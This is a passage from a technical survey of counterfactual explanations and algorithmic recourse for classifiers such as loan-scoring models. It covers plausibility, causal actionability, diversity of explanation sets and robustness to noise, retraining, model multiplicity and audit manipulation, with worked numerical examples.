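The same process can edit an image. The software adds enough noise to blur the details but keep the overall layout, then removes it while using the classifier's gradient to move the image towards the target class. Text needs a different generator because words can't change by small amounts. Deleting words, as Martens and Provost did, can leave a document that nobody would write. Instead, an editing program can blank out some words, have a language model fill the gaps, and repeat until the classifier changes its decision.

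When a generator edits one feature of an image, it can also change others that tend to occur with it in its training data. For example, it might add glasses when making a face look older, because many of the older people it was trained on wear them. A viewer then can't tell which change affected the classifier. The program can test this by undoing the changes one at a time and running the classifier again.

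Another approach is to change the classifier. *Counterfactual Training* (2026) generates counterfactuals while the classifier is still learning, and uses them to teach it to give plausible explanations. On average, this reduced the paper's main measure of implausibility by almost 60 per cent on an artificial dataset, by about 10 per cent on three real tabular datasets and by about 6 per cent on MNIST. In the paper's example, which starts from a handwritten 0, the counterfactuals are hard to recognise as digits after ordinary training but recognisable after the new training. A second measure showed no significant improvement on MNIST, so the example may overstate the improvement. The main measure also did not improve significantly on the Adult dataset of census records. The paper suggests that Adult's many categorical features made it hard to generate enough valid counterfactuals during training.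 The approach also does not help someone who has to explain a classifier that is already in use.

### Rare cases that look unrealistic

These methods all treat what is common in the data as realistic, and that can be unfair to unusual people. Suppose a lender has 990 customers of one type and 10 of another, and the two groups are equally spread out. The density in the middle of the small group is 1/99 of the density in the middle of the large one. If a user of *FACE* sets the minimum density at 5 per cent of the highest value, *FACE* rules out all ten real customers in the small group as counterfactuals. An applicant who resembles them will get advice to become more like the majority, or no advice.

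The local outlier factor reduces this problem by comparing the density around a record with the density around its nearest neighbours. A score near 1 means the two densities are similar, and a much higher score marks an outlier. The ten customers would score about 1 if the method used five neighbours per record. With twenty neighbours, it would have to include members of the distant large group, and all ten customers would look like outliers.

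Markou, Kalogeraki and Gunopulos (2026), in *FCx*, use the local outlier factor to steer a variational autoencoder towards dense regions. They accept that a candidate may obey every rule about what can change and still be far from the other candidates, but they treat it as an outlier because they consider it less likely to be feasible. That may be true on average, but it is no reason to reject a particular candidate. As they define it, the score also compares a counterfactual with other generated counterfactuals, so a candidate can look isolated simply because the generator rarely produces that type of record.

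When C-CHVAE finds no counterfactual, there may be no realistic alternative, or the lender's data may include too few people like the applicant. Having someone review a counterfactual with a low density score is safer than discarding it automatically.

### Rules about what can change

A counterfactual can describe a realistic person whom the applicant can't become. The simplest safeguards apply to one feature at a time. DiCE, a method by Mothilal and colleagues, lets users list the features that may change or set a range for each, such as an income of no more than 200,000. Other rules limit the direction of change, so that age, for example, can only increase. *FACE* enforces such rules by removing links from its graph. It can remove every link between people of different sexes, for example, and further links for an applicant who refuses to get divorced. For network traffic or software files,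 the rules must also ensure that a real flow or file could have the proposed values.

Rules that apply to one feature at a time miss impossible combinations of features. Mothilal and colleagues show four counterfactuals for a 22-year-old woman in the Adult dataset who finished high school and whom the classifier predicts to earn no more than $50,000. In one of them she is still 22 but has a professional degree, is married and works 57 hours a week.

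To see how often counterfactuals are infeasible, Mothilal and colleagues checked those DiCE generated on the Adult data against two rules: a higher level of education requires a higher age, and nobody's level of education can fall. Nearly 80 per cent of the counterfactuals changed education, and over a third of those broke a rule, mostly by adding a degree without raising the person's age. Results were worse for people who already had a master's, doctorate or professional degree, though the paper reports this in two slightly different ways. In the text, as many as half of all the counterfactuals for these people propose a lower degree, while in the chart's caption almost half of the changes to education are infeasible.

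One suggestion is to generate counterfactuals first and then filter out those that break the rules. This is easy, but it may leave a person with none. The rule about age is also very lenient, because it would allow a counterfactual in which a high-school graduate gains a doctorate and ages only one year.

Markou and colleagues build similar rules into the training of their generator. One rule is that age can't fall, and another is that age must rise if education does. Neither prevents a counterfactual from lowering someone's level of education. The rules are penalties added to several other terms, so they discourage violations without ruling them out, although Markou and colleagues describe the result as guaranteed feasibility. Similarly, Wachter and colleagues' penalty could leave a search short of the boundary.

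One method uses an algorithm to infer a causal graph, in which arrows run from causes to effects, from statistical patterns in the data. It then adds a penalty that encourages features to vary together if the graph links them, and independently if it doesn't. This can go wrong if the penalty counts only direct links, because one feature can affect another through a third. If education raises income and income raises savings, then education and savings rise together although no arrow joins them directly. The penalty would wrongly encourage them to vary independently.

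### Letting other features respond

Rules that forbid bad combinations of features don't show how a change in one feature will affect another, such as how a pay rise will affect a person's savings. Karimi and colleagues therefore replaced the list of changed features with a list of interventions in a structural causal model. An intervention sets one or more features to new values, and the model's equations determine the effect on the other features.

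For the loan applicant from earlier, a raise from $75,000 to $85,000 was enough because her balance grew with her salary. Suppose a balance equals 30 per cent of salary plus a personal amount that covers everything else. Thirty per cent of her old salary is $22,500 and her balance is $25,000, so her personal amount is $2,500. The model keeps that amount when it recalculates her balance for the new salary. The raise is the only change she has to make, because the extra savings follow from it. Adding to her savings directly would not change her salary, since the model has no arrow from balance to salary.

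Recourse based on a causal graph depends on that graph being correct. Li, Sinnott and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Recourse under Causal Graph Ambiguity*, point out that several graphs can fit the same data equally well. Their example is a mortgage applicant with savings and debt. If savings reduce debt, saving more should also lower her debt. If debt prevents saving, extra savings will leave her debt unchanged, and the lender may refuse her again. In this example, the easiest action under each graph fails under the other. Changing both savings and debt directly works under either graph, but takes slightly more effort.

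Some methods look for the easiest action that works under every causal graph that fits the data. Because the equations within each graph are also uncertain, these methods can require the expected score to exceed the classifier's threshold by a margin that grows with this uncertainty. Sometimes no action meets these requirements. For example, if an applicant can change only one feature, and that feature affects the one the classifier uses in some graphs but not in others, no action can work under all of them.

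They therefore also tried requiring success under only a set share of the graphs. In a simulation with 20 features and 1,000 people, this raised the number who received advice from 341 to 436 but lowered the number whose advice worked from 251 to 184. The success rate among those who got advice fell from 74 to 42 per cent. An applicant who spends a year following bad advice may be worse off than one who got none, so the stricter rule looks better here even though it leaves more people without an answer.

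Li and colleagues could count true successes only because they had simulated the data and knew the correct model. They also started from a given set of candidate graphs. A real lender would have to estimate that set from its data and might leave out the correct graph.

### What a particular person can do

Even a correct causal model doesn't show whether a particular applicant can get a raise. *From Universal to Individualized Actionability* (Budde, Majumdar and colleagues, 2026) adds two kinds of personal constraint to Karimi and colleagues' framework. Hard constraints exclude features the person can't act on. Soft constraints record how difficult the remaining changes would be and how far each could go. For example, someone might be able to raise her income by up to 10 per cent easily, but her savings by 50 per cent only with great effort.

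The constraints restrict an applicant's actions but not the consequences of those actions. An applicant who has no money left to save can rule out saving more as an action, but her balance may still grow after a raise. A method that froze her balance at $25,000 would exclude the $85,000 salary that gets her the loan.

Budde and colleagues propose collecting this information before calculating any advice. People could sort features into those they can and can't change, rank the changeable ones by difficulty, or give each a difficulty score. The researchers assume that people will answer truthfully, reasoning that a false answer would only produce advice the person can't use. That assumption is reasonable for someone who intends to make the changes, but much less so for someone who only wants to know what to put on the form without making them.

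Budde and colleagues found that treating people's preferences about which features to change as hard constraints substantially reduced both validity and plausibility. With fewer features to work with, a method may have to push the remaining ones to unusual values, and it may fail to reach the target class. Soft constraints caused smaller reductions, but the advice sometimes still involved the features that people least wanted to change. The experiments also revealed differences between social groups in the cost and plausibility of the advice, which were hidden when the method assumed everyone could change the same features.

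## Generating a diverse set of counterfactuals

A lender can show applicants several counterfactuals and let them choose, instead of asking them in advance what they can change. A single counterfactual may be useless to the person who receives it. *Multi-Objective Counterfactual Explanations* (Dandl, Molnar and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of advice to reduce one's number of pregnancies. An applicant whose employer has frozen pay can't easily act on a counterfactual that raises her salary, but she might be willing to ask for a smaller loan.

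Offering several counterfactuals is useful only if they differ meaningfully. Dandl and colleagues show results for a 48-year-old woman whose probability of diabetes is 89 per cent according to a logistic regression. The integer programme of Ustun and colleagues returned three counterfactuals for her, all of which lower her age to 28.36 and her blood glucose reading from 120 to 57. The second also reduces the thickness of a skin fold from 37 to 36.81, and the third reduces her number of pregnancies from 11 to 10.92. A trivial extra change was evidently enough for a counterfactual to count as new, so all three make essentially the same suggestion, which she can't follow because she can't lower her age.

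### Why restarting the search is not enough

Wachter and colleagues ran their search from several random starts and kept only the best result. Russell (2019), in *Efficient Search for Diverse Coherent Explanations*, points out that keeping all the results cannot produce a varied set for a linear classifier, because the objective then has only one minimum. In the two-feature example, where the boundary is 2a + b = 5 and the original input is (1, 1), every start leads towards (2, 1) under Manhattan distance. None leads to (1, 3), which is also on the boundary but changes b instead of a.

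With a neural network, starting the search from different points may produce different counterfactuals, but the runs are independent, so two can easily end at the same or nearly the same counterfactual. The problem is worst when most features are categorical, because the search then has few distinct places to end.

### Scoring the whole set at once

DiCE searches for all k counterfactuals together. To make them differ, its objective needs a term that compares the candidates with each other. If it only averaged the single-counterfactual objective over the k candidates, the best possible set would be k copies of the best single counterfactual, because each term would involve only one candidate.

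DiCE takes that term from determinantal point processes, which are probability models that assign higher probability to sets whose members are less alike. It calculates the similarity of every pair of candidates as 1/(1 + distance), which is 1 for identical candidates and approaches 0 as they move apart. These similarities form a square matrix K with 1s on its diagonal. The determinant of K measures the diversity of the set. For two candidates with similarity s, it is 1 − s².

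The full objective, which the search minimises, is

(1/k) Σ loss(cᵢ) + (0.5/k) Σ distance(cᵢ, x) − det(K)

Here x is the original input, the cᵢ are the candidates, and the loss is the hinge loss, which falls to zero once the classifier's raw score reaches 1. The determinant has a minus sign because more diversity should lower the total. Mothilal and colleagues chose the weights, 0.5 for distance and 1 for diversity, by trying a grid of values. They used the same weights for every input because it seemed wrong to give people counterfactuals generated under different settings. *DiCE-Extended* (Bakir, Goktas and Akyuz, 2025) keeps the determinant and both weights and adds a term for stability under small changes.

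In the two-feature example, suppose the search has to choose between two pairs of counterfactuals. The points in the first pair, (2, 1) and (1, 3), are 3 apart in Manhattan distance, so their similarity is 1/4 and the determinant is 1 − 1/16 = 0.9375. The points in the second pair, (2, 1) and (2.1, 1), are 0.1 apart, so their similarity is 1/1.1, or about 0.909, and the determinant is about 0.174.

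| Term | (2, 1) and (1, 3) | (2, 1) and (2.1, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean hinge loss | 1 | 0.9 |
| 0.5 × mean distance from (1, 1) | 0.75 | 0.525 |
| Determinant (subtracted) | 0.9375 | 0.174 |
| Total | 0.81 | 1.25 |

The second pair is closer to the original input and has a slightly lower loss, because (2.1, 1) is a little past the boundary. The first pair still scores better on the objective because its greater diversity outweighs both advantages.

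In larger sets, the determinant heavily penalizes near-duplicates. Adding (2.1, 1) to the first pair lowers it from 0.9375 to 0.16, whereas the average distance between members only falls from 3 to 2.07. An exact duplicate lowers it to zero, however varied the rest of the set is. The determinant also never exceeds 1, so moving candidates further apart eventually adds little. It is already 0.9375 for two candidates 3 apart, and would be 0.999 if they were 30 apart.

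The determinant also depends on the features' units. If the example recorded both features in tenths, (2, 1) and (2.1, 1) would be one unit apart and their determinant would rise to 0.75. DiCE rescales every feature to run from 0 to 1 before the search, which makes the units consistent but not meaningful. The determinant also shrinks as the set grows. If every pair of candidates is 1 apart, the determinant is 0.75 for two candidates and only 0.011 for ten, so a weight of 1 gives diversity much less influence in the larger set.

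### Restoring features one at a time

The objective has no term for sparsity, because a count of changed features has no useful gradient. DiCE instead increases sparsity after the search by setting numerical features back to their original values, one at a time, as long as the predicted class stays the same. It only resets features that changed by less than a threshold, which depends on how much the feature varies in the data.

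Suppose the search ends at (2.45, 1.1), where the score is 1. Restoring b to 1 lowers the score to 0.9, so the classifier still accepts the input and the counterfactual now changes only a. Restoring a as well would give back the original input. The step either restores a feature completely or leaves it alone, so it doesn't lower a from 2.45 to 2, which would be enough. It also makes the members of a set more alike, since each restored feature returns to its original value.

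### DiCE's experiment

Mothilal and colleagues tested the method on four datasets: Adult census records, German credit records, LendingClub's peer-to-peer loans, and COMPAS records of US defendants. They trained a small neural network and a logistic regression on each, picked 500 test inputs at random and requested up to ten counterfactuals per input. A counterfactual counted towards validity only if it differed from the others in its set.

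For the neural networks, DiCE achieved close to 100 per cent validity on all four datasets, however many counterfactuals it generated per input. Random restarts matched this on LendingClub, but on COMPAS, where only one of the five features is numerical, most of the ten counterfactuals they produced were invalid or duplicates. Even on LendingClub, where random restarts produced few duplicates, DiCE's sets of ten were up to eleven times as diverse in their numerical features as those of the simpler methods, which hardly varied the categorical features.

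DiCE's counterfactuals were further from the original input than those of the simpler methods. The loss of proximity was at most about 30 per cent for categorical features, and restoring features to their original values recovered some of the loss for numerical features. Some loss is unavoidable in a diverse set, because every counterfactual other than the nearest is at least as far from the input.

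Mothilal and colleagues measured the sets of counterfactuals and tested how well a set lets a simple program imitate the classifier near the original input. They did not test the sets with people, leaving that to future work.

### Forbidding changes already used

Russell had earlier proposed a method for linear classifiers that finds counterfactuals one at a time. It uses an integer programme to find the nearest counterfactual, forbids the changes that counterfactual made, and solves the problem again. In the two-feature example, the first answer is (2, 1). The method then freezes feature a and gets (1, 3). Freezing feature b as well would leave no solution, so the method drops the restriction on b, gets (1, 3) again and stops.

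Some features in credit data mix quantities with special codes. For example, a field for the number of months since a missed payment may instead contain a code for "no record". For these features, the method forbids only the particular change already made, so a feature that has moved to one code can still move to another. For one applicant in a credit-scoring dataset, the only counterfactual changed an external risk estimate from "no record" to 72. Only the missing entry kept that applicant from a good score, and supplying it might be fairly easy.

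Later counterfactuals can also reveal something about a classifier that the nearest one does not. Russell trained a logistic regression on the law-school data and explained its above-average prediction for a white student. The nearest counterfactual lowered the student's entrance exam score from 39 to 33.9, and the second lowered the GPA from 3.1 to 2.5. The third changed only the student's race, from white to Black, and this was enough to make the prediction below average. Someone who saw only the first counterfactual would have had no reason to suspect racial bias.

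On the logistic regressions, Mothilal and colleagues found that DiCE returned more valid and more diverse counterfactuals than Russell's method. On the Adult and LendingClub data, DiCE's counterfactuals were also closer to the original input, probably because Russell's method can't reuse an effective change and must use less effective ones instead. Russell's method never found more than four counterfactuals for any COMPAS defendant. Mothilal and colleagues count that as a failure because they measure validity against the number requested, but Russell considers it an advantage that the method stops when it can't find anything new. Four distinct suggestions may well be better for a reader than ten that overlap.

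### Returning every reasonable compromise

DiCE's two weights are guesses about what people want. Dandl and colleagues avoid weights with MOC (multi-objective counterfactuals), a genetic algorithm that gives each candidate separate scores for validity, proximity, sparsity and plausibility. One candidate dominates another if it is at least as good on all four scores and better on at least one. The candidates that no other candidate dominates form the Pareto set. MOC returns the whole set so that users can weigh the objectives afterwards, according to *counterfactuals* (2023), which describes a software package that includes MOC.

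Dandl and colleagues tried MOC on a 22-year-old woman who wanted to borrow 5,951 over 48 months. The classifier gave her a probability of 0.41 of being a good credit risk, and she needed 0.5. MOC returned 136 candidates, of which only 82 were valid, meaning they reached 0.5. The others stayed in the set because they did better on some other score, such as proximity. *A Novel Multi-Objective Evolutionary Algorithm for Counterfactual Generation* (2025) identifies this lack of a validity guarantee as a problem and ranks the objectives by priority instead. All 82 valid counterfactuals shortened the loan, and 86 per cent of them also changed the amount borrowed. The repetition is useful in one way, because the applicant can see from it that the length of the loan matters a great deal.

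A Pareto set can also leave out an option that someone would want. In the two-feature example, (2, 1) and (1, 3) are both valid and both change one feature, but (2, 1) is closer, so it dominates (1, 3) unless (1, 3) is more plausible. MOC partly compensates by favouring candidates with unusual feature values when choosing which to keep for the next round, but a dominated candidate is still left out of the Pareto set.

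Some counterfactuals in the set may be impossible. For the 48-year-old woman with a high predicted risk of diabetes, one of MOC's counterfactuals lowers her glucose reading from 120 to 3.29, which nobody could survive. The plausibility score averages a counterfactual's differences from the nearest real record over all eight features, so a single impossible value can add at most an eighth to the score.

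A genetic algorithm may miss parts of the true Pareto set, and methods guaranteed to find the whole set can be slow. *P²CE* (2026) reports that one such method took 100 seconds to explain a neural network on one dataset, while its own approximate search took less than a second.

### Choosing real records and drawing samples

The simplest way to get a realistic counterfactual is to take a real record from the data. Dandl and colleagues use a baseline that returns the nearest record with the desired prediction. The ten nearest such records would usually describe similar people. One remedy is to divide the data into groups, for example by age, and take one counterfactual from each. Another would be to choose records using the determinant from DiCE, since determinantal point processes are normally used to select varied subsets. In a small dataset, though, the second or third choice may be far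 from the applicant.

A generative model can produce as many new records as needed. *Feature-based Learning for Diverse and Privacy-Preserving Counterfactual Explanations* (Vo, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) describes an earlier method that estimates how the changeable features vary among people who share the applicant's fixed ones. That method draws many samples from this distribution and discards those that fail requirements such as validity. The paper's own method, L2C, learns a separate distribution for each changeable feature and the probability that the feature changes. Without the change probabilities, L2C's counterfactuals were diverse but changed many features. Once trained, such a model can quickly produce sets for many applicants, while DiCE has to run a new search for each one.

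However, sampling alone doesn't guarantee variety. If most of the probability lies in one region, most of the samples will too, so a set of four may contain four versions of the same suggestion.

### Different values, different features, different actions

*Achieving Diversity in Counterfactual Explanations* (Laugel, Jeyasothy and colleagues, 2023) reviews 33 methods and finds that they define diversity differently. Some, including MOC, generate counterfactuals that balance criteria differently. For example, one may be very close to the original input while another changes very few features. Others, including DiCE, generate counterfactuals that are far apart in feature space. A few generate counterfactuals that require different actions, which usually means changing different features or moving the same feature in opposite directions.

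Two end points can be far apart even when both change the same feature. In the two-feature example, (2, 1) and (6, 1) are 4 apart, and both raise a. The pair (2, 1) and (1, 3) is only 3 apart but offers a choice between raising a and raising b. The first pair is more diverse by a distance-based measure, but most people would probably find the second more useful.

DiCE's objective has the same weakness. The hinge loss pushes candidates to a score of 1, which (2.5, 1) and (1, 4) both reach by changing one feature. The objective totals 0.16 for this pair. Replacing (1, 4) with (1.9, 2.2) lowers the total to 0.03, because the new point is closer to the original input and still far enough from (2.5, 1) to keep most of the diversity reward. The search would therefore choose a pair in which both counterfactuals raise a, which doesn't help someone who can't change a.

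Counterfactuals can differ in many features and still all require a change the person cannot make. Mothilal and colleagues give four counterfactuals for a LendingClub borrower with an income of $69,996 and a loan grade of D. The four vary her credit history, home ownership, state of residence and income, which ranges from $61,477 to $130,572. But all of them raise the loan grade to A or B, and LendingClub sets that grade. Marking the grade as fixed would solve the problem, but someone would have to notice it first.

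Counterfactuals that change different features may still require the same action. One might raise an applicant's salary and another her bank balance, but she may need a better-paid job to achieve either. Knowing whether two changes require the same action takes a causal model or the applicant's own knowledge.

Laugel and colleagues classify 24 of the 33 methods in their review as designed to produce diversity in feature values. They argue that this kind of diversity helps users little except as a proxy for diversity in actions, although it may help developers debug a model. They also argue that users have to be able to see the differences. A borrower can see that one option changes her income and another her debt, but not that one lies in a denser region of the data.

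### How many to show

The argument for showing several counterfactuals is partly based on research into teaching. Laugel and colleagues cite work with medical students in which using a single analogy for a complex concept created a high risk of misconceptions. They also cite a 2023 study by Bove and colleagues, in which giving non-experts several counterfactual examples for a classification task improved both their measured understanding and their satisfaction.

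Other user evidence is less encouraging. *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images* (2022) describes user tests of counterfactual explanations as mixed and sometimes inconclusive, and notes that factors such as familiarity with the subject may matter more. *Features of Explainability* (2022) describes a study that asked people whether a system's recommendation would change if an input changed. They took longer, found the task harder and made more mistakes than when they had to predict the recommendation. If people find one hypothetical change this hard to reason about, ten could easily be too many. Mothilal and colleagues raise the possibility of choice overload but do not study it.

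*Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities* (2025) suggests that people may find a counterfactual with only one change too shallow. A set of such counterfactuals would be easy to read but might not convince people.

Long lists also get worse towards the end. For one of Russell's applicants, the first counterfactual had three changes and the last had thirteen, including an oldest account opened 803 months (about 67 years) ago. Because the method had already used up the effective changes, the later counterfactuals combined many weak ones. They also grew more alike, since they kept a few large changes and varied the minor ones. Russell recommends cutting such lists short before showing them to consumers. Each additional counterfactual also reveals more of the decision boundary, which Vo and colleagues note makes the system more vulnerable.

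Two or three counterfactuals that change different features seem a sensible start for a loan applicant. If she rejects one because she can't change her salary, the lender can hold her salary fixed and search again, so she doesn't have to look through a list of 82 for an option that leaves it unchanged.

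## Changes and manipulations that make a counterfactual fail

A loan applicant may need months to act on a counterfactual, and the lender may then refuse her again. She may have missed the target slightly. The lender may have retrained its classifier, or switched to an equally accurate one that draws the decision boundary elsewhere. It may also have trained the classifier to give misleading counterfactuals. Ahmed and colleagues point out that a robustness test has to suit the cause of failure, so a method that withstands one of these problems may fail on another.

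### Missing the target slightly

Pawelczyk, Datta and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Recourse*, give the example of someone who is told to raise her salary by $500 and gets a raise of $499.95. If the counterfactual was exactly on the boundary, the missing five cents cost her the loan. They call the probability that such errors undo a counterfactual its invalidation rate. They treat the errors as random noise that follows a normal distribution with the same spread, σ, in every feature. For a linear classifier the rate is then

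1 − Φ(s / (σ‖w‖))

Here s is the score at the counterfactual, ‖w‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared weights, and Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below t. On the boundary, s is 0, so the rate is one half no matter how small the errors are.

The two-feature classifier from earlier sections accepts an input when 2a + b − 5 is at least 0, and the nearest counterfactual to (1, 1) by Manhattan distance is (2, 1). If σ is 0.1, an invalidation rate of 5 per cent requires a score of 1.645 × σ × ‖w‖, or about 0.37, since the classifier's ‖w‖ is √5. Raising a to about 2.18 achieves this and increases the distance from 1 to 1.18. A rate of 1 per cent requires a to be about 2.26.

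Pawelczyk and colleagues propose PROBE, a method that lets the recipient choose the rate. It adds a penalty to the usual search objective whenever the rate at the current candidate is above the chosen value. For a nonlinear classifier, it estimates the rate from the slope of the score at the candidate. Pawelczyk and colleagues report that PROBE's counterfactuals required changes about a third as large as those of two methods that prepare for the worst case, and were more robust to noise. One of the two methods, ROAR, protects against changes to the classifier rather than noise, so it was at a disadvantage in this comparison.

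The noise model only roughly describes what people do. Under it, overshooting the target and falling short are equally likely, but an applicant who can see her own salary can wait until it passes the target before she reapplies. The model fits better when she can't control the result precisely, as with a credit score.

### When the lender retrains the classifier

Suppose new data lead the lender to lower the weight of a from 2 to 1.9. The counterfactual (2, 1) now scores 3.8 + 1 − 5 = −0.2, so the classifier rejects it. A 5 per cent change in one weight has invalidated the advice, and the applicant would have needed to raise a to 2.11.

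ROAR (robust algorithmic recourse), which Upadhyay, Joshi and Lakkaraju (2021) present in *Towards Robust and Reliable Algorithmic Recourse*, prepares for such changes by solving

min over x′ of max over δ of [loss(x′, w + δ) + λ d(x, x′)]

Here, w denotes the classifier's weights, and δ is a change to them within a limit that the user sets. The loss is high when the classifier with the changed weights would reject x′. The search finds the permitted change that most increases the loss for the current candidate, then moves the candidate in the direction that most improves the objective under that change. It repeats these two steps until the objective converges.

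The table shows how far an applicant at (1, 1) must move to be sure of acceptance if the constant stays at 5. With no allowance for change, the distance is 1.

| Limit | Distance if every weight can change by the limit | Distance if the changes can add up to the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.16 | 1.11 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.67 |
| 1 | 4 | 3 |

Allowing for small changes in the model adds little to a counterfactual's distance from the original input, but as the limit on those changes is raised, the distance grows faster than the limit. In Upadhyay and colleagues' experiments with Manhattan distance, ROAR's counterfactuals were between 0.9 and 3.3 times as far from the original input as those of Wachter and colleagues' method, and many more of them survived retraining. Upadhyay and colleagues also prove an upper bound on the extra distance. But at 95 per cent confidence, one term of the bound is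 1.22 times the greatest possible distance between any two inputs, so the bound gives an applicant little reassurance.

ROAR handles nonlinear classifiers by using LIME to fit a linear approximation around the original input. On the German credit data, only 78 per cent of its counterfactuals for a neural network reached the target class before any retraining. *RoCourseNet* (2022) criticises this reliance on LIME, which can be inconsistent and unfaithful to the classifier. Its method trains a counterfactual generator against simulated worst-case shifts in the data, but it trains the classifier at the same time, so a lender can't use it with an existing classifier.

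### The cheapest protection

Some of the distance that ROAR adds is unnecessary, because its objective can have several local minima even when the classifier is linear, and a gradient search may stop at a poor one. *Learning-Augmented Robust Algorithmic Recourse* (2024) gives a method guaranteed to find the best solution for linear classifiers and logistic regression when every weight can change by up to the limit. *Optimal Robust Recourse with $L^p$-Bounded Model Change* (Kyaw, Kayastha and Jabbari, 2025) gives a similar guarantee when the limit applies to the total change across weights.

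Their method relies on the fact that the most harmful change then puts the whole allowance on the weight of the largest feature. With d features, there are only 2d such changes, since each weight can rise or fall. For each change, the method finds the best counterfactual among the inputs for which that change is the most harmful. It then keeps the best result overall.

In the two-feature example with a limit of 0.1, when a is at least as large as b, the most harmful change is lowering the weight of a, and the nearest safe counterfactual is (2.11, 1), at a distance of 1.11. When b is at least as large as a, the most harmful change is lowering the weight of b, and the nearest safe counterfactual is (1.72, 1.72), at a distance of 1.45. The two cases in which a weight rises produce nothing closer, so the method returns (2.11, 1).

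Kyaw and colleagues state their guarantee for a family of limits on the change to the weights, including a limit on its Euclidean size, but the proof seems to hold only for a limit on the sum of the absolute changes. At (2, 1), a change of Euclidean size 0.1 lowers the score by 0.2 if it is all on the weight of a, but by up to 0.224 if it is spread over both weights. The method therefore misses the most harmful change. Their experiments all use a limit on the sum.

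The methods are compared on an objective, where lower is better: the loss under the most harmful change plus λ times the distance. For logistic regression, ROAR's objective was at least 21 per cent higher than the optimum in every setting, and in one it was 1.04 against 0.04. When λ was very small, ROAR seemed to change every feature, while the new, optimal method changed at most one or two more than at larger λ. For neural networks, the new method also relies on a local linear approximation and has no guarantee, but its objective was still lower than ROAR's in every setting, by amounts ranging from negligible to more than 80 per cent.

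All these methods put the burden of the lender's freedom to retrain on the applicant. The lender could instead promise to approve anyone who follows its advice within, say, a year. The lender would then bear the risk that the old classifier was wrong about some of these applicants, which seems fairer because the lender decides when to retrain.

### When too many people follow the advice

A counterfactual can also fail even if the lender keeps the same scoring model. Suppose 100 people apply for 20 loans and the 20 highest scores win. If 30 of the rejected applicants raise their scores to that of the lowest winner, they still haven't outscored any of the winners. *Algorithmic Recourse Under Competition* (Jabbari, 2026) proposes choosing both who receives advice and what score they should aim for, taking into account the expected rise in the threshold. Setting an individual target for each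 person made more of the advice succeed, but at a higher cost. Where a low or medium success rate was enough, a common target was generally more cost-effective. Under either approach, a lender with a fixed number of loans can't honestly promise success to everyone it advises.

### Equally accurate classifiers

Two equally accurate classifiers can classify particular people differently. If a and b usually rise together in the lender's data, a rule that accepts when a + 2b ≥ 5 will make nearly the same decisions as the original rule, 2a + b ≥ 5. But it rejects (2, 1), the original rule's nearest counterfactual to (1, 1), because that point scores only 4. The second rule's nearest counterfactual is (1, 2). Both counterfactuals are at a distance of 1 from (1, 1), but the nearest point that both rules accept is (1.67, 1.67), at a distance of 1.33.

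*Optimizing Recourse Under Predictive Multiplicity* (Jabbari, 2026) measures this effect with sets of similarly accurate classifiers. For one set, 24 logistic regressions fitted to the German credit data, each rejected person could change their standardised features by a Euclidean distance of up to 2. On average, 92.5 per cent of people could satisfy a given classifier within this limit. Only 64.4 per cent could satisfy every classifier if allowed a different change for each, and 57.2 per cent could satisfy all 24 with a single change. With a limit of 5, nearly everyone could.

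Jabbari's method, ORPM, searches for the single change by weighting the classifiers. It finds the candidate with the lowest weighted loss, increases the weights of the classifiers that score this candidate worst, and repeats, usually for 200 rounds. In the two-feature example, if the current candidate is (2, 1), the second rule gains weight, which moves the next candidate towards a higher b. On the German data, ORPM succeeded for 57.1 per cent of people, almost exactly the maximum possible. The method has a guarantee for linear classifiers, but for neural networks it relies on a local search that may miss the best answer.

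A counterfactual that satisfies every classifier in the set may still fail on a new one. Jabbari tested counterfactuals from a method that finds the nearest input accepted by all of 12 neural networks. At most 2 per cent were accepted by all of 50 new networks. This is a demanding test, but the result is expected because the nearest such input lies on the boundary of at least one of the original 12. ORPM uses the whole budget to move counterfactuals away from the boundaries, and it did much better on most datasets. On one large credit dataset, however, none of its counterfactuals satisfied all 50 new classifiers, even though they all satisfied the 24 linear classifiers it was given.

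An applicant who will reapply to the same lender only needs to satisfy the classifier the lender is using at that time. Protection against 24 alternatives is worthwhile if the lender is likely to switch classifiers or if she plans to apply elsewhere. The disagreement between classifiers should also make her cautious about treating a counterfactual as advice on becoming a better borrower, because an equally good classifier might have led to a different counterfactual.

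### Classifiers trained to mislead

Auditors sometimes use counterfactuals to check a classifier for discrimination. If women who are refused loans have to change much more than men to be accepted, the classifier may be discriminating against women. *Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2021) showed that a classifier's owner can train it to pass this check and still favour one group.

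The manipulation works because a gradient search can stop at a distant counterfactual when a closer one exists. Slack and colleagues trained neural networks so that searches starting from people's real records found counterfactuals about equally far away for both groups. If the model's owner first changed the favoured group's records slightly in a particular way, the same search found much closer counterfactuals. In their illustration, the owner changes a male loan applicant's age by half a year.

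Their main experiment used data on US communities, with 99 features per community, and a classifier that predicts whether a community has a high risk of violent crime. The favoured group was communities without a Black majority. They trained a separate network for each of four search methods and measured the average distance to a counterfactual for communities that the network rated high-risk.

| Search method | Majority-Black communities | Other communities | Other communities, altered records |
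|---|---|---|---|
| Wachter and colleagues | 35.68 | 35.31 | 1.76 |
| A sparser variant | 54.16 | 52.05 | 22.59 |
| Search guided by typical examples | 22.35 | 22.65 | 8.50 |
| DiCE | 49.62 | 42.63 | 9.57 |

An auditor using Wachter and colleagues' method would find a difference of 1 per cent between the groups, but the owner could offer the favoured communities counterfactuals a twentieth as far away. The manipulation was less well hidden with DiCE, which still showed a gap of 7. Most of the manipulated networks were nearly as accurate as an ordinary one, and the worst lost about three percentage points. Checking plausibility would not have exposed them either, because their counterfactuals looked about as realistic as usual.

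Equal distances are therefore weak evidence of fairness when the owner knew how the auditor would search. Slack and colleagues tried several remedies on the network built to deceive Wachter and colleagues' method. Adding random noise to each record before the search worked best, cutting the hidden advantage from a factor of 20 to 1.2. The network trained to deceive this version of the search was also only 75 per cent accurate, compared with 81 per cent for one not trained to deceive. Starting the search from a random point left an advantage of 4.3. Letting the search change fewer features and using a smaller network also helped, but a network with a quarter of the parameters was markedly less accurate. An outside auditor can add noise or restrict the features but cannot choose the size of the network.

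The auditor could also keep the search method secret. Slack and colleagues point out that regulators often publish their tests for transparency, and they leave open whether a network trained to deceive one method would deceive another. A method guaranteed to find the nearest counterfactual would prevent this deception, but their networks, with four layers of 200 neurons, are probably too large for the exact solvers described earlier.

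### Whether a diverse set is safer

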